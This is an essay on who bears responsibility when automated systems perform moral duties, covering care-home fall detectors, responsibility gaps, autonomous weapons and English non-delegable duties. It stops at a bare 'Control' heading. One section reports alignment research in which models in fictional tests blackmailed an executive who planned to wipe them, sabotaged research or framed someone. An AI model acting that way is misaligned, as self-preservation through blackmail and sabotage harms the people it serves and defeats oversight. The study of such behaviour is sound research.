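# Who is responsible when a machine carries out a moral duty

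## Duties, machines and the kinds of responsibility

Ethics, law and economics all study responsibility for automated systems. The subject concerns what happens to an obligation when a person or organisation hands the work to a machine, whether that is watching over a patient, braking for a pedestrian or replying to someone in crisis. The machine does the work without understanding why it matters. If it fails, people want to know who deserves blame, who must explain and who must pay. There is also the question of who, if anyone, deserves credit when it succeeds.

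### A care home and its night rounds

In a hypothetical care home, a night nurse looked into each room every two hours for years. The home then ended these rounds and installed a fall-detection system, with a sensor in each bedroom ceiling and a model that the developer had trained on recordings of people moving and falling. When the model detected a fall, the nurse's phone rang. For two years the system worked, and the nurse often reached a fallen resident within minutes. Then a resident fell beside an unusual walking frame, of a type that was rare in the training recordings. The model classed the scene as ordinary and sent no alert. The resident lay on the floor with a broken hip until breakfast.

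Real homes have made much the same exchange. *AI in care homes to reduce falls and hospital stays*, from the regional NHS body South West London ICB, reports a pilot that cut unnecessary night-time checks by 75%. Lancaster University's *Care home falls cut by a third with use of smart lights* reports that the average response time to a fall in Lancashire and South Cumbria dropped from 11 minutes to about three. BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* reports a 49.2% decline in falls in a Dorset pilot of sound sensors. These figures compare periods before and after the change, so other changes in the homes may explain part of the gain. Still, given these results, and because a nurse on two-hourly rounds can also miss a fall for up to two hours, it is hard to say that the invented home did wrong simply by ending its rounds.

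The home is the deployer because it used the system for a task it would otherwise have done itself. It owed its residents a proper watch at night. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, points out that many such duties concern results as well as efforts. Parents, for example, must make sure their children eat, not just try to. On that reading, the home had a duty to find the resident promptly, and choosing a well-reviewed product was not enough to fulfil that duty. The nurse owed the residents care and owed the home the work on the rota, which after the change meant going wherever the phone indicated. The developer had no contract with the resident. It owed the home an honest account of what the system could detect, and it owed the people being monitored some testing of the system on people like them.

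The system had no duty to anyone. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) say in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that AI systems can have tasks but not moral or legal duties. Whether the home met its own duty through the system's two years of good detection is a separate question.

### Five ways of being responsible

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, reprinted in Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, to show that the word "responsible" has several senses. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, and the doctors thought him sane and so responsible for his actions. He said that winter storms were responsible for the loss of the ship, but a court still held him responsible. Arguments about machines go wrong by confusing these senses, so we need to keep them apart when discussing the care home.

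Causal responsibility is the loosest kind. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The model's error, the unusual frame, the developer's choice of recordings and the home's decision to stop the rounds all meet this test. Several of these are failures to do something, and philosophers dispute whether an absence can cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* avoids the dispute by suggesting that it may be enough that the harm would not have occurred if the person had acted. Storms and toddlers can cause harm without deserving blame, so identifying the causes of a harm does little to settle who is to blame for it.

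Role responsibility is having a duty or task. Porter and colleagues hold that such an assignment should be clear, suited to its setting, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If the new rota had told the nurse to "remain alert to system failure" across forty bedrooms, the nurse would have had a responsibility on paper that nobody could have carried out. A working sensor in a quiet room and a failing sensor look identical from the nurses' station, and the only way to tell them apart is to walk the corridor, which the home had stopped asking the nurse to do.

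Blameworthiness means deserving blame, and philosophers usually make it depend on control and knowledge. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces both conditions back through Hart to Aristotle. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, illustrates them with a visitor who breaks a Ming vase. The visitor is not to blame if he stumbled into the vase because a running child shoved him, since he lacked control. He is also not to blame if he opened a door into the vase without knowing that someone had just put it there, provided that nobody could have expected him to know.

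The nurse had neither control over the model nor any sign that it had failed. The manager who ended the rounds did control that decision, so the manager's responsibility depends on what the manager knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists what a person may need to be aware of to be responsible: the action itself, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. Being unaware of these things is an excuse, but usually only if the person is not to blame for being unaware. In the encyclopedia's example, a gym employee presses what he takes for a light switch and starts a treadmill with a woman standing on it. His excuse is weak if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread. A manager who never opened the developer's list of untested equipment is in the same position. Michael Zimmerman and some others would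 count the unread booklet against the employee only if he knew, when he threw it out, that he was doing wrong. Very few managers would be blameworthy by that standard.

The developer's responsibility depends partly on how precisely one must foresee a harm. Anyone who sells a fall detector knows that it will miss some falls, but the developer did not foresee a miss involving this frame. Some philosophers require a belief about the very kind of event that occurred, which would excuse the developer. Others require only a belief that someone might come to harm, so the developer would have no such excuse. Even then, the developer did wrong only if the risk was unreasonable, and it may have been reasonable to sell a system that catches more falls than the nurse used to catch. Perhaps nobody meets both the foresight and the wrongdoing conditions, though it still seems that someone should bear responsibility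 for the broken hip. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) surveys the dispute over such cases.

Praise usually depends on the same two conditions, but philosophers have written far less about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, minimally decent behaviour seems too little to earn praise. If that is right, the home gets no particular credit for the two good years, because it did only what it owed.

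Answerability means owing others an explanation and a response. Duff separates it from blame with the case of a driver who has damaged a parked car. The owner may demand an explanation before anyone knows whether the driver was at fault. The driver might reply that a small boy ran into the road, or that the steering failed despite regular maintenance. Either reply averts blame but concedes that there was something to answer for. A driver who shrugged and walked off would deserve criticism for that alone. Duff concludes that moral answerability is typically strict, meaning that it covers innocent accidents too. So the resident's family may ask why nobody came, and the manager must reply even if no one is to blame. The sensor's log may help with the explanation, but only a person or an institution can apologise or bring back the rounds.

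Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm or repair it. It often accompanies blame, but Johnson describes a company that must pay for a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. The home or the developer could likewise be liable for the hip injury without deserving blame. The detector could not be liable because, as Porter and colleagues note, no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons.

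### What "non-reasoning" can mean in 2026

The fall detector sorts shapes, and nobody supposes that it understands anything, so "non-reasoning" is a fair description of it. The term is less suited to the language models that a home could install instead, which can draw inferences, solve hard problems and write fluent essays about the dignity of frail people. It is still disputed whether these models recognise moral reasons as reasons. A model might treat a resident's pain as a reason to send help, or the pain might be only an input that training has linked to a certain output. A system without moral understanding is a machine that affects what people owe one another but does not recognise moral reasons as reasons, however clever it is otherwise.

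The evidence that models are skilled at moral analysis has grown stronger. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six leading models with laypeople and professional philosophers. The models outdid the laypeople on standard vignettes, but several did significantly worse than people at picking out the morally relevant facts when the experimenters mixed them with many irrelevant ones. Picking out such facts is a good part of a night nurse's job.

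Those models are old now. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) returned to MoReBench, a set of dilemmas with marking schemes written by philosophers. Models' free-form answers had earned roughly 60 to 75% against those schemes. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the schemes themselves, and an automated judge found that three frontier models captured 83.6 to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. That is a lot of moral knowledge, but it may not be much more than that, because one of the smallest models captured 81.2% while its own answers scored only 54.4%. Listing what matters in a dilemma seems easy for models, and Zhu and Lazar treat organising those points into a reasonable answer as a separate ability.

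In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar thinks current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. But Lazar distinguishes recognising and understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says research so far has mostly studied whether systems recognise reasons.

A paper in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May and researchers at Google DeepMind distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the relevant considerations. They cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether researchers asked for a brief open reply or a multiple-choice one. May told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses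 the "facsimile problem", a related worry that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids people's feet because it avoids every obstacle, so it is sensitive to people only incidentally. Semler thinks chatbots are a subtler case. Developers tune them on human ratings, so a chatbot avoids sexist text because raters marked it down, and it would have produced such text if they had liked it. Semler compares this to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

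Taken alone, this argument proves too much. A child raised by sadists may well become sadistic, but nobody infers from this that well-raised adults are merely tracking their parents' approval. Semler answers that children develop the capacity to reflect critically on moral principles, and that systems built on pattern recognition and ratings do not seem able to acquire it. Much of the evidence offered for this claim about AI systems concerns models from 2024 or earlier. The claim may also hold for later models, but it needs to be tested on them.

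### Are AI systems moral agents?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a moral agent as one that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for its conduct. According to Porter and colleagues, the dominant view in philosophy is that AI systems are not moral agents. Philosophers defend this view on different grounds, citing AI systems' lack of sentience, consciousness, understanding, or any capacity to act for reasons of their own.

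The appeal to understanding is the one most closely connected with blame. Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be a contented sadist like his father. Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold JoJo responsible, since his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Gary Watson adds that blame is a form of communication and has no point when the person blamed cannot understand it. A family that shouted at the ceiling sensor would be expressing anger to something that could not understand them. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, do not require such understanding and would blame JoJo because his conduct reflects his judgements about other people. Even on this view, a fall detector cannot be blamed, because it makes no such judgements.

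*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that moral responsibility requires sentience. Blaming someone makes sense only if the blame can affect them in body or mind, and present machines cannot be hurt or shamed. Sentience is not enough, however, since dogs can suffer but are not morally responsible for the vases they tip over. The chapter leaves open whether some future machine might be sentient.

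Porter and colleagues base their case on the claim that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. A famous 1969 example from Harry Frankfurt casts doubt on this argument. A man, Jones, does something of his own accord while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. If Frankfurt is right, a lack of alternatives does not disqualify a machine from being responsible. Porter and colleagues would then have to argue that the machine makes no choice at all. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) takes roughly this view, arguing that responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments and regard its actions as its own, while a language model only maps inputs to probable outputs.

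Some of the dissenters propose weaker criteria for moral agency. Floridi and Sanders proposed in 2004 that interactivity, autonomy and adaptability are enough. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, offers ten functional criteria, such as sensitivity to context, arguing that the older criteria assumed transparent machines, whereas language models are opaque. Opacity is a good reason to change how we test for moral agency, but a weaker reason to change what we are testing for. Semler complains that such revisions often fail to explain why the concept of moral agency needed revising. Other dissenters keep the existing criteria and think machines could meet them. Christian List argues that an AI system with the right organisation could meet the conditions that philosophers already apply to corporations. Semler agrees that artificial moral agents are possible in principle, even without consciousness,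 but finds none among existing systems.

The dispute changes little for the care home at present. A detector that learns nothing after installation is not adaptable, so it fails even Floridi and Sanders's test. If the home had installed a language model that met all ten of Brophy's criteria, the family might have had one more party to question. The manager would still have owed them an explanation, because the home decided to end the rounds.

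## Which duties a machine can discharge

A tenant who pays the rent by standing order has fulfilled the duty to pay it. The bank's computer does not understand what rent is, but the landlord has the money and is owed nothing more. However, if the landlord wronged the tenant and set up a program to send letters of regret, the landlord would still owe the tenant an apology.

A person discharges a duty by doing what it requires, or by having someone or something else do it, so that nobody has a further claim. Paying rent is an outcome duty, which is satisfied by a certain result, however it comes about. Apologising is a duty of regard, because only someone who appreciates what is at stake can do it. A machine can discharge an outcome duty on somebody's behalf by producing the result. It is much less clear whether a machine could discharge a duty of regard, or how many duties are of that kind.

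A rough test of whether a machine can discharge a duty is whether the recipient would still have a claim after learning that nothing involved in the act understood it.

### Four cases

When a car brakes by itself and avoids hitting a pedestrian who has stepped into the road, it satisfies the pedestrian's claim not to be hit. Braking is an outcome duty, meaning that the result fulfills it regardless of motive. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that motive does not determine whether an act is right, so someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing even if he only hoped for a reward.

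A bank refuses a loan and must give its reasons. If it only has to list the facts that counted against the applicant, a machine can do that. But the applicant may reply that the rule itself is unfair, perhaps because it penalises a year spent caring for a dying parent. Then the bank owes a reply from somebody with the authority to change the rule or defend it. A model could draft that reply, but the bank would have to take responsibility for it.

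Someone in crisis writes to a helpline, and a language model answers. If the person is in danger, the helpline has an outcome duty to get them help. If it advertised a volunteer who will listen, it also owes them a human listener. Someone who later learned that a model had answered would have a complaint, but much of it would be about the deception. The case is harder if they knew from the start. They may have no claim left if they felt better afterwards, but they may well have a claim if they wanted a person and could not reach one.

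Criminal sentencing is the duty that most requires regard for the person. The defendant has a claim to an outcome, namely a lawful and proportionate sentence. Many people think the defendant also has a claim to a hearing before somebody who understands what ten years in prison means.

Most jobs therefore contain duties of both kinds, and asking whether a machine can take over the whole job is a mistake. Even on night rounds in the care home, the nurse did more than look for falls, and might also say a few words to a resident who was lying awake.

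### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that good results are not enough, at least in war. They discuss autonomous weapons, which would choose whom to kill without a human deciding each time.

One of their two arguments is that a robot can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can write moral judgement down as a set of principles, and that nobody can. To support the claim that nobody can, they rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. McDowell may be right about codes, but the claim that a robot needs written principles has become less plausible. John Danaher objected at the time, in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), that machine learning lets a system infer patterns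 from sample cases without anyone spelling out the principles. Developers now build language models in roughly this way.

The other argument applies however developers build the machine. Suppose a weapon picks exactly the targets that a good soldier would pick. According to Purves and colleagues, it still does not act for the right reasons, because it does not act for reasons at all. Acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire on one common view, and an attitude of counting something as a reason on another. They think a machine has none of these.

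Purves and colleagues compare the weapon to two human soldiers, a racist who wants to kill people of a certain race and a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. Even if both killed only legitimate targets, most of us would be uneasy about an army that recruited such men as a matter of policy, and Purves and colleagues think we should be uneasy about the weapon on the same grounds. They also appeal to just war theory, which has long required those who fight to have a right intention.

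The racist is a poor comparison because he has contempt for his victims and a machine has none. The sociopath is closer, but much of the unease about him is surely worry about what he will do later, which the example asks us to set aside. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, adds that real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons. Young would prefer a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason to soldiers who will probably act for the right one. Only soldiers certain to act for the right reason would be better than the machine in this respect.

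It also matters who gets killed. Danaher imagines a soldier of sound judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine that does so 5% of the time. Over a hundred targets, the soldier would make fifteen more wrongful attacks than the machine, despite having better reasons for acting. Purves and colleagues accept that a difference like this could justify using the machine. They claim only that its lack of right reasons always counts against using it, and that other considerations can outweigh this. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, which two of them later wrote with Michael Skerker, acknowledges that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine should be much worse than being killed by a person.

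The argument is weaker still for outcome duties. A civilian has a claim not to be shot, and a weapon that does not fire satisfies that claim whether or not it had a reason. The driverless car likewise gives the pedestrian everything they were owed. Right reasons affect how much moral credit an act deserves, which is a separate question from whether it fulfills the duty. If people ever owe each other right reasons, they more plausibly owe them to someone they kill than to someone they spare.

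Reasons do matter to outcome duties in practice. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheating is bad for business will cheat once it becomes safe. People who act for the right reasons tend to keep doing the right thing when circumstances change, so their reasons are evidence of how they will behave in untested cases. For example, a nurse who cared about the fallen resident would not have needed training on unusual walking frames.

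### Respect and the weight of a decision

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues for duties of regard outside war. She focuses on judges, doctors and others who make life-changing decisions about people with whom they already have a relationship. She claims that handing such a decision to AI can degrade the affected person's dignity even if the AI decides exactly as a human expert would.

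The argument rests on recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are entitled to simply as persons. Susienka thinks that in a grave decision this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight". That person has to endorse the judgement for this particular defendant or patient, knowing what it will do to their life. A judge who reads out a sentence that a model produced has not done this. She thinks an AI system cannot do it either, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share our vulnerability.

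She thinks having a human sign off on the result would not help much. Supervisors are reluctant to overrule a machine, and American courts often came to treat COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, as the whole assessment, though nobody meant it to stand alone. She also thinks handing over the decision harms the people who give it up. Judges who must impose a harsh sentence themselves have a chance to question whether the law is right, and a society that automates sentencing loses many of those chances.

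She argues in part that an AI system judges people by statistics about others like them. This seems to me the weakest part of her case, since experienced judges also generalise from earlier defendants, and a language model can read a defendant's whole file.

The hardest objection for Susienka is that getting the decision right is also a form of respect. Suppose a solemn and attentive judge gives a defendant a sentence three years too long, and a machine would not have made that mistake. It would be odd to tell the defendant that the judge had shown more respect for their dignity. Many real hearings are also hurried, and the judge may barely look up. Young's point about soldiers applies here too, because the argument compares the machine with an attentive judge whom many defendants will never meet.

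Susienka allows that AI may sometimes be the best option, and that someone from a group that courts have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge. This is a large concession, because if defendants can waive the claim to a human decision, as people can waive most other claims, a court could offer them the choice. A defendant cannot waive the harm to judges and citizens, but that harm comes from automating sentencing in general and does not show that any one defendant has been disrespected.

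Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, questions whether people should always bear the burden of tragic choices. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients may do nothing wrong and still be troubled by the choice for years. Danaher thinks that handing some choices like this to a machine could spare people that burden with fewer drawbacks than handing them to another person, though he does not say this is always a good idea. His argument is fairly persuasive for triage during an epidemic, but less so for sentencing, where we might want the judge to feel troubled by the decision.

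What respect requires may also change. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow treats these requirements as partly a matter of convention. He also thinks it matters whether a machine makes a decision or only carries out a person's decision. A judge who uses a model only to find similar cases still decides the case herself.

### Moral understanding and deference

A judge or doctor might still make the decision but take the machine's word for what is right. They could then lack an understanding of why it is right. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) illustrates this with the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat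 is wrong, but she does not understand why.

For Hills, understanding why something is wrong is a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons on their own, and do the same in a similar case where the details have changed. Memorising the friend's explanation would not give Eleanor these abilities, just as memorising a proof does not enable a student to solve the next problem.

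Suppose a doctor asks a very reliable model whether to tell a patient's brother about a diagnosis. The model's answer is no, because the patient has not consented. The doctor says nothing, and the diagnosis stays private. The next day the brother rings and says he may have the same inherited disease. This changes the reasons for and against telling him, and a doctor who knows only the model's verdict must ask again.

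Hills sees a further problem with deferring. In her view, an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, and the doctor kept quiet because the model advised it. Paulina Sliwa, however, has defended moral testimony, and asking for advice does seem to be what a conscientious person does when unsure. The patient has lost nothing so far, since keeping a secret is an outcome duty, but will if the doctor later has to justify the decision and can only repeat what the model produced.

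The larger worry is that people who leave their judgements to AI will lose practical wisdom, which comes only with practice. Yang (2026) discusses this warning, from Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, in *Against Moral Deference*, and replies that people will have a reason to keep thinking for themselves because machines cannot bear responsibility. I doubt that this reason is strong enough, since the judges who relied on COMPAS did so even though they were responsible for their sentences.

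### Teaching a model why

If understanding helps people handle new cases, it might help models too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested something like this in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The work began with a known fault in Claude Sonnet 4 and other models, which in fictional tests sometimes did seriously harmful things to reach a goal. In one test, a model reads company emails, learns that an executive is about to wipe it, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

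Across three such tests, the original misbehaviour rate was 22%. The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in very similar situations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then trained it on new examples in which the assistant also declined but discussed its ethical reasons more fully, and the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets, so the difference seems to come from the explanations.

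In another set of examples, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these examples (a token is a short piece of text) lowered the rate to around 1%, matching the effect of about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. The result depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) that describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no special training.

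After practising giving advice to others, the model behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself. This looks much like the ability Hills describes, to handle a similar case with different details. The model also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour, whereas training on examples that closely resembled the tests mainly improved the test scores.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a finite set of situations, that they mostly used small and mid-sized models, and that they do not fully understand why some of the methods work. Training on stories of well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, which is still high. After such training, models also gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe.

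The results also do not show that the model recognises moral reasons as reasons. The "reasoning" in these experiments was text that the assistant wrote for the user, and Semler's doubts about trained good behaviour apply to it too. This may not matter much for an outcome duty, because a deployer needs the system to behave well in cases nobody foresaw, and training on explanations seems to help with that.

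### Handing over the work and keeping the duty

However good the system becomes, the duty still belongs to the deployer. English law has a similar idea for human contractors.

In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson and suffered a serious brain injury. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for an outside contractor, not for the council that ran the school. Normally, someone who takes reasonable care in hiring an independent contractor is not liable for the contractor's negligence. The girl's lawyers argued that the council had a non-delegable duty, meaning it had to make sure that whoever taught the lesson took care.

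The court agreed that the council had such a duty. Lord Sumption explained that a school may delegate the work, and usually does, but the duty remains with the school. Lady Hale added that this responsibility is "not discharged simply by choosing apparently competent people to do it". The court did not decide whether anyone at the pool had been negligent, and sent the case back to the High Court to establish the facts.

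Lord Sumption wanted to keep such duties exceptional, so he listed the features of cases in which they arise. The injured person is especially vulnerable or dependent, and Lord Sumption named care-home residents as a likely example. That person is already in the defendant's care and has no say in how the defendant provides it. The defendant has handed a central part of that care to a contractor, along with the control that goes with it. Finally, the contractor has been negligent in providing that part of the care. The duty does not cover everything a school arranges. For example, a council that only has to organise and pay for a taxi to school is not liable for the driver's carelessness.

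The judgment did not deal with machines, but lawyers have begun to apply it to them. Conventus Law's *New world order* suggests that a patient could use the idea against an NHS trust that let AI read a mammogram without an internal double-check. The trust would then remain liable for the standard of the reading.

The non-delegable duty makes a care home liable for a missed fall only if someone was negligent. If a contractor's night watchman dozes off and misses a fall, he is negligent, and the care home may have to pay. A sensor cannot be careless, so if it misses the same fall, the resident would have to show that a person behind it was negligent, such as a developer who skipped obvious tests. Replacing a human contractor with a machine could therefore leave the resident with less legal protection, even if the machine misses fewer falls.

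Morally, the home may have failed the resident all the same, if Adams is right that duties like this one concern results.

### Who gets the credit

The people who used to do the work may have earned some praise for it, even if the home earns little when the machine succeeds. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm discuss this loss in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021). An achievement is, roughly, a valuable result that someone produces through their own effort and skill. As machines take over the difficult part, the results may improve while the workers' contribution shrinks. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap and regard it as the counterpart of the more familiar gap in blame.

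A nurse who notices a faint sound behind a closed door and finds a resident on the floor has achieved something by noticing. If a detector sends the room number to the nurse's phone instead, a nurse who goes there has done the job properly, but most of the skill was in the detector. Some of the credit goes to the engineers who built it and to a manager who tested several products and chose well. Their achievement is different from the first nurse's, because none of them noticed this resident.

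Purves and colleagues mention a similar "merit gap" for weapons that perform admirably, and find it much less troubling than a gap in blame. That seems right for the person who benefits. A resident whom the nurse reaches within three minutes has no complaint if nobody deserves credit for it. But the nurse might have a complaint, because being good at noticing when someone needs help is a large part of what makes nursing worth doing, and a better detector leaves less noticing for nurses to do.

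## The argument that no one is to blame, and its critics

Philosophers described a gap in blame well before anyone described a gap in credit. The idea goes back to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, which Danaher describes as "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (The Irish Times, 2023). The literature on blame gaps is now large, and much of it disputes whether machines create them.

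### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines, for which people assign responsibility to whoever had control. The manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and anyone who uses it as specified takes responsibility for the results. If someone burns his house down with a candle, he is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because nobody who lights a candle expects an explosion.

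In some accidents, nobody had enough control. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars, where a radio signal from Earth takes twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for this and that society bears the cost.

Matthias then gives the vehicle a program that learns. After crossing a patch of ground, it stores a picture and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to judge similar ground later. The vehicle again falls into a hole. The technician did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias also gives more everyday examples. A lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor,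 and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. A robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child.

In Matthias's account, programmers lose control gradually. A conventional program is a list of instructions that its author can read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so people have to test it to find out what it will do. If it keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. Such a system also learns by trial and error, so it makes some errors even when it is working normally. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for them.

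The care home's fall detector only partly fits this description. Nobody could have predicted from its weights what it would miss, but it stopped learning before the home bought it, so the developer could have tested the exact version the home used. A test with that walking frame would probably have shown the fault.

### Who is to blame for a robot's war crime?

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system has full knowledge of the situation and a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI system does it.

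Sparrow starts with the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. His main point is that an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

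Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. This works for artillery, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss. Sparrow agrees that it also works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But the army wanted this weapon because it selects targets well, and if it really chooses them, the officer's orders influence the choice without determining it. Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

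The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that we can blame only what we could in principle punish. He argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would punish it only if it suffered. Its suffering would also have to matter to us, so that we would feel we had wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using robots, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and describes Sparrow's version as the most fully developed.

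Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier. A child acts independently enough that the officer does not control what happens, but does not understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects robots to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army that uses them must therefore either hold no one responsible for some killings or punish officers for things they could not control. Requiring a human to approve each attack would help for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement as battles become too fast for people to follow and enemies learn to jam the radio links.

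### The argument step by step

Together, Matthias and Sparrow give us roughly this argument:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and knew enough about what might happen.
2. For some harms that machines cause, no developer or user had that control and knowledge.
3. The machine cannot be to blame.
4. Someone ought to be to blame, since a human being who did what the machine did would be.
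5. Therefore some harms leave a responsibility gap.

Sparrow adds that a just war requires somebody who can take responsibility for each death. If no one can, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

Without the claim that someone ought to be to blame, every landslide would leave a responsibility gap. The version here follows the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose definition Da Silva discusses. For Himmelreich, a gap occurs when a "merely minimal agent" does something that nobody is responsible for, but that a human would have been responsible for doing. An autonomous weapon might be a minimal agent, but a landslide is not an agent at all. Da Silva's own definition also includes cases where some people are to blame, but for much less than the harm seems to call for.

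Few critics dispute that present machines cannot be to blame, although Champagne (2025) mentions one philosopher, Søvik, who thinks we may blame robots that feel nothing. There is more disagreement about whether blame depends on control and knowledge. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace this to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Philosophers had generally assumed that a person either is or is not responsible, and that this settles whether we should resent what they did. Strawson reversed the order, arguing that our practices of resentment, gratitude and the like are what make people responsible.

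Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors and found none who both accepted Strawson's view and believed in the responsibility gap. This is unsurprising, because if people already resent the company behind a robot, and responsibility consists of such resentment, it is hard to see how a gap could open. However, Strawson's followers have to admit that resentment can be misplaced. A society that blamed toddlers for their tantrums would be making a mistake, and the obvious explanation is that toddlers lack control and understanding. Anyone who gives that explanation has to consider whether the programmers also lacked control and understanding.

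### What people would lose

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) starts from the psychological claim that people want to punish whoever causes serious harm. As robots take over more of the work, they will cause more of the harm, and people will want to punish the robots or the companies behind them. Often neither will deserve it. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap, and one danger is that people will pick a scapegoat. The gap requires only that people want to blame somebody, so it could exist even if nobody ought to be to blame for the harm. Da Silva therefore treats it as a separate problem.

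Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think Matthias and Sparrow noticed only one of four gaps, the "culpability gap". It arises when several people contribute to a harm, such as an avoidable crash involving an automated car, and each has a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people with ready excuses will take less care, and that victims will find it harder to get compensation.

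The other gaps concern explanations and duties. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient, which is a gap in moral accountability. When a government agency lets a private contractor's software shape its decisions, citizens may be unable to find out the reasons for them, which is a gap in public accountability. Engineers who think only about technical performance may never see that preventing harm is part of their job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a gap in active responsibility.

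Da Silva objects that these problems have different causes and need different remedies. A system that explained its diagnoses would help the doctor talk to the patient, but if a diagnosis was wrong and everyone had been careful, there would still be nobody to blame. That seems right, though the gaps do affect each other, because engineers who never ask what might go wrong can later truthfully say that they did not know.

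### Control

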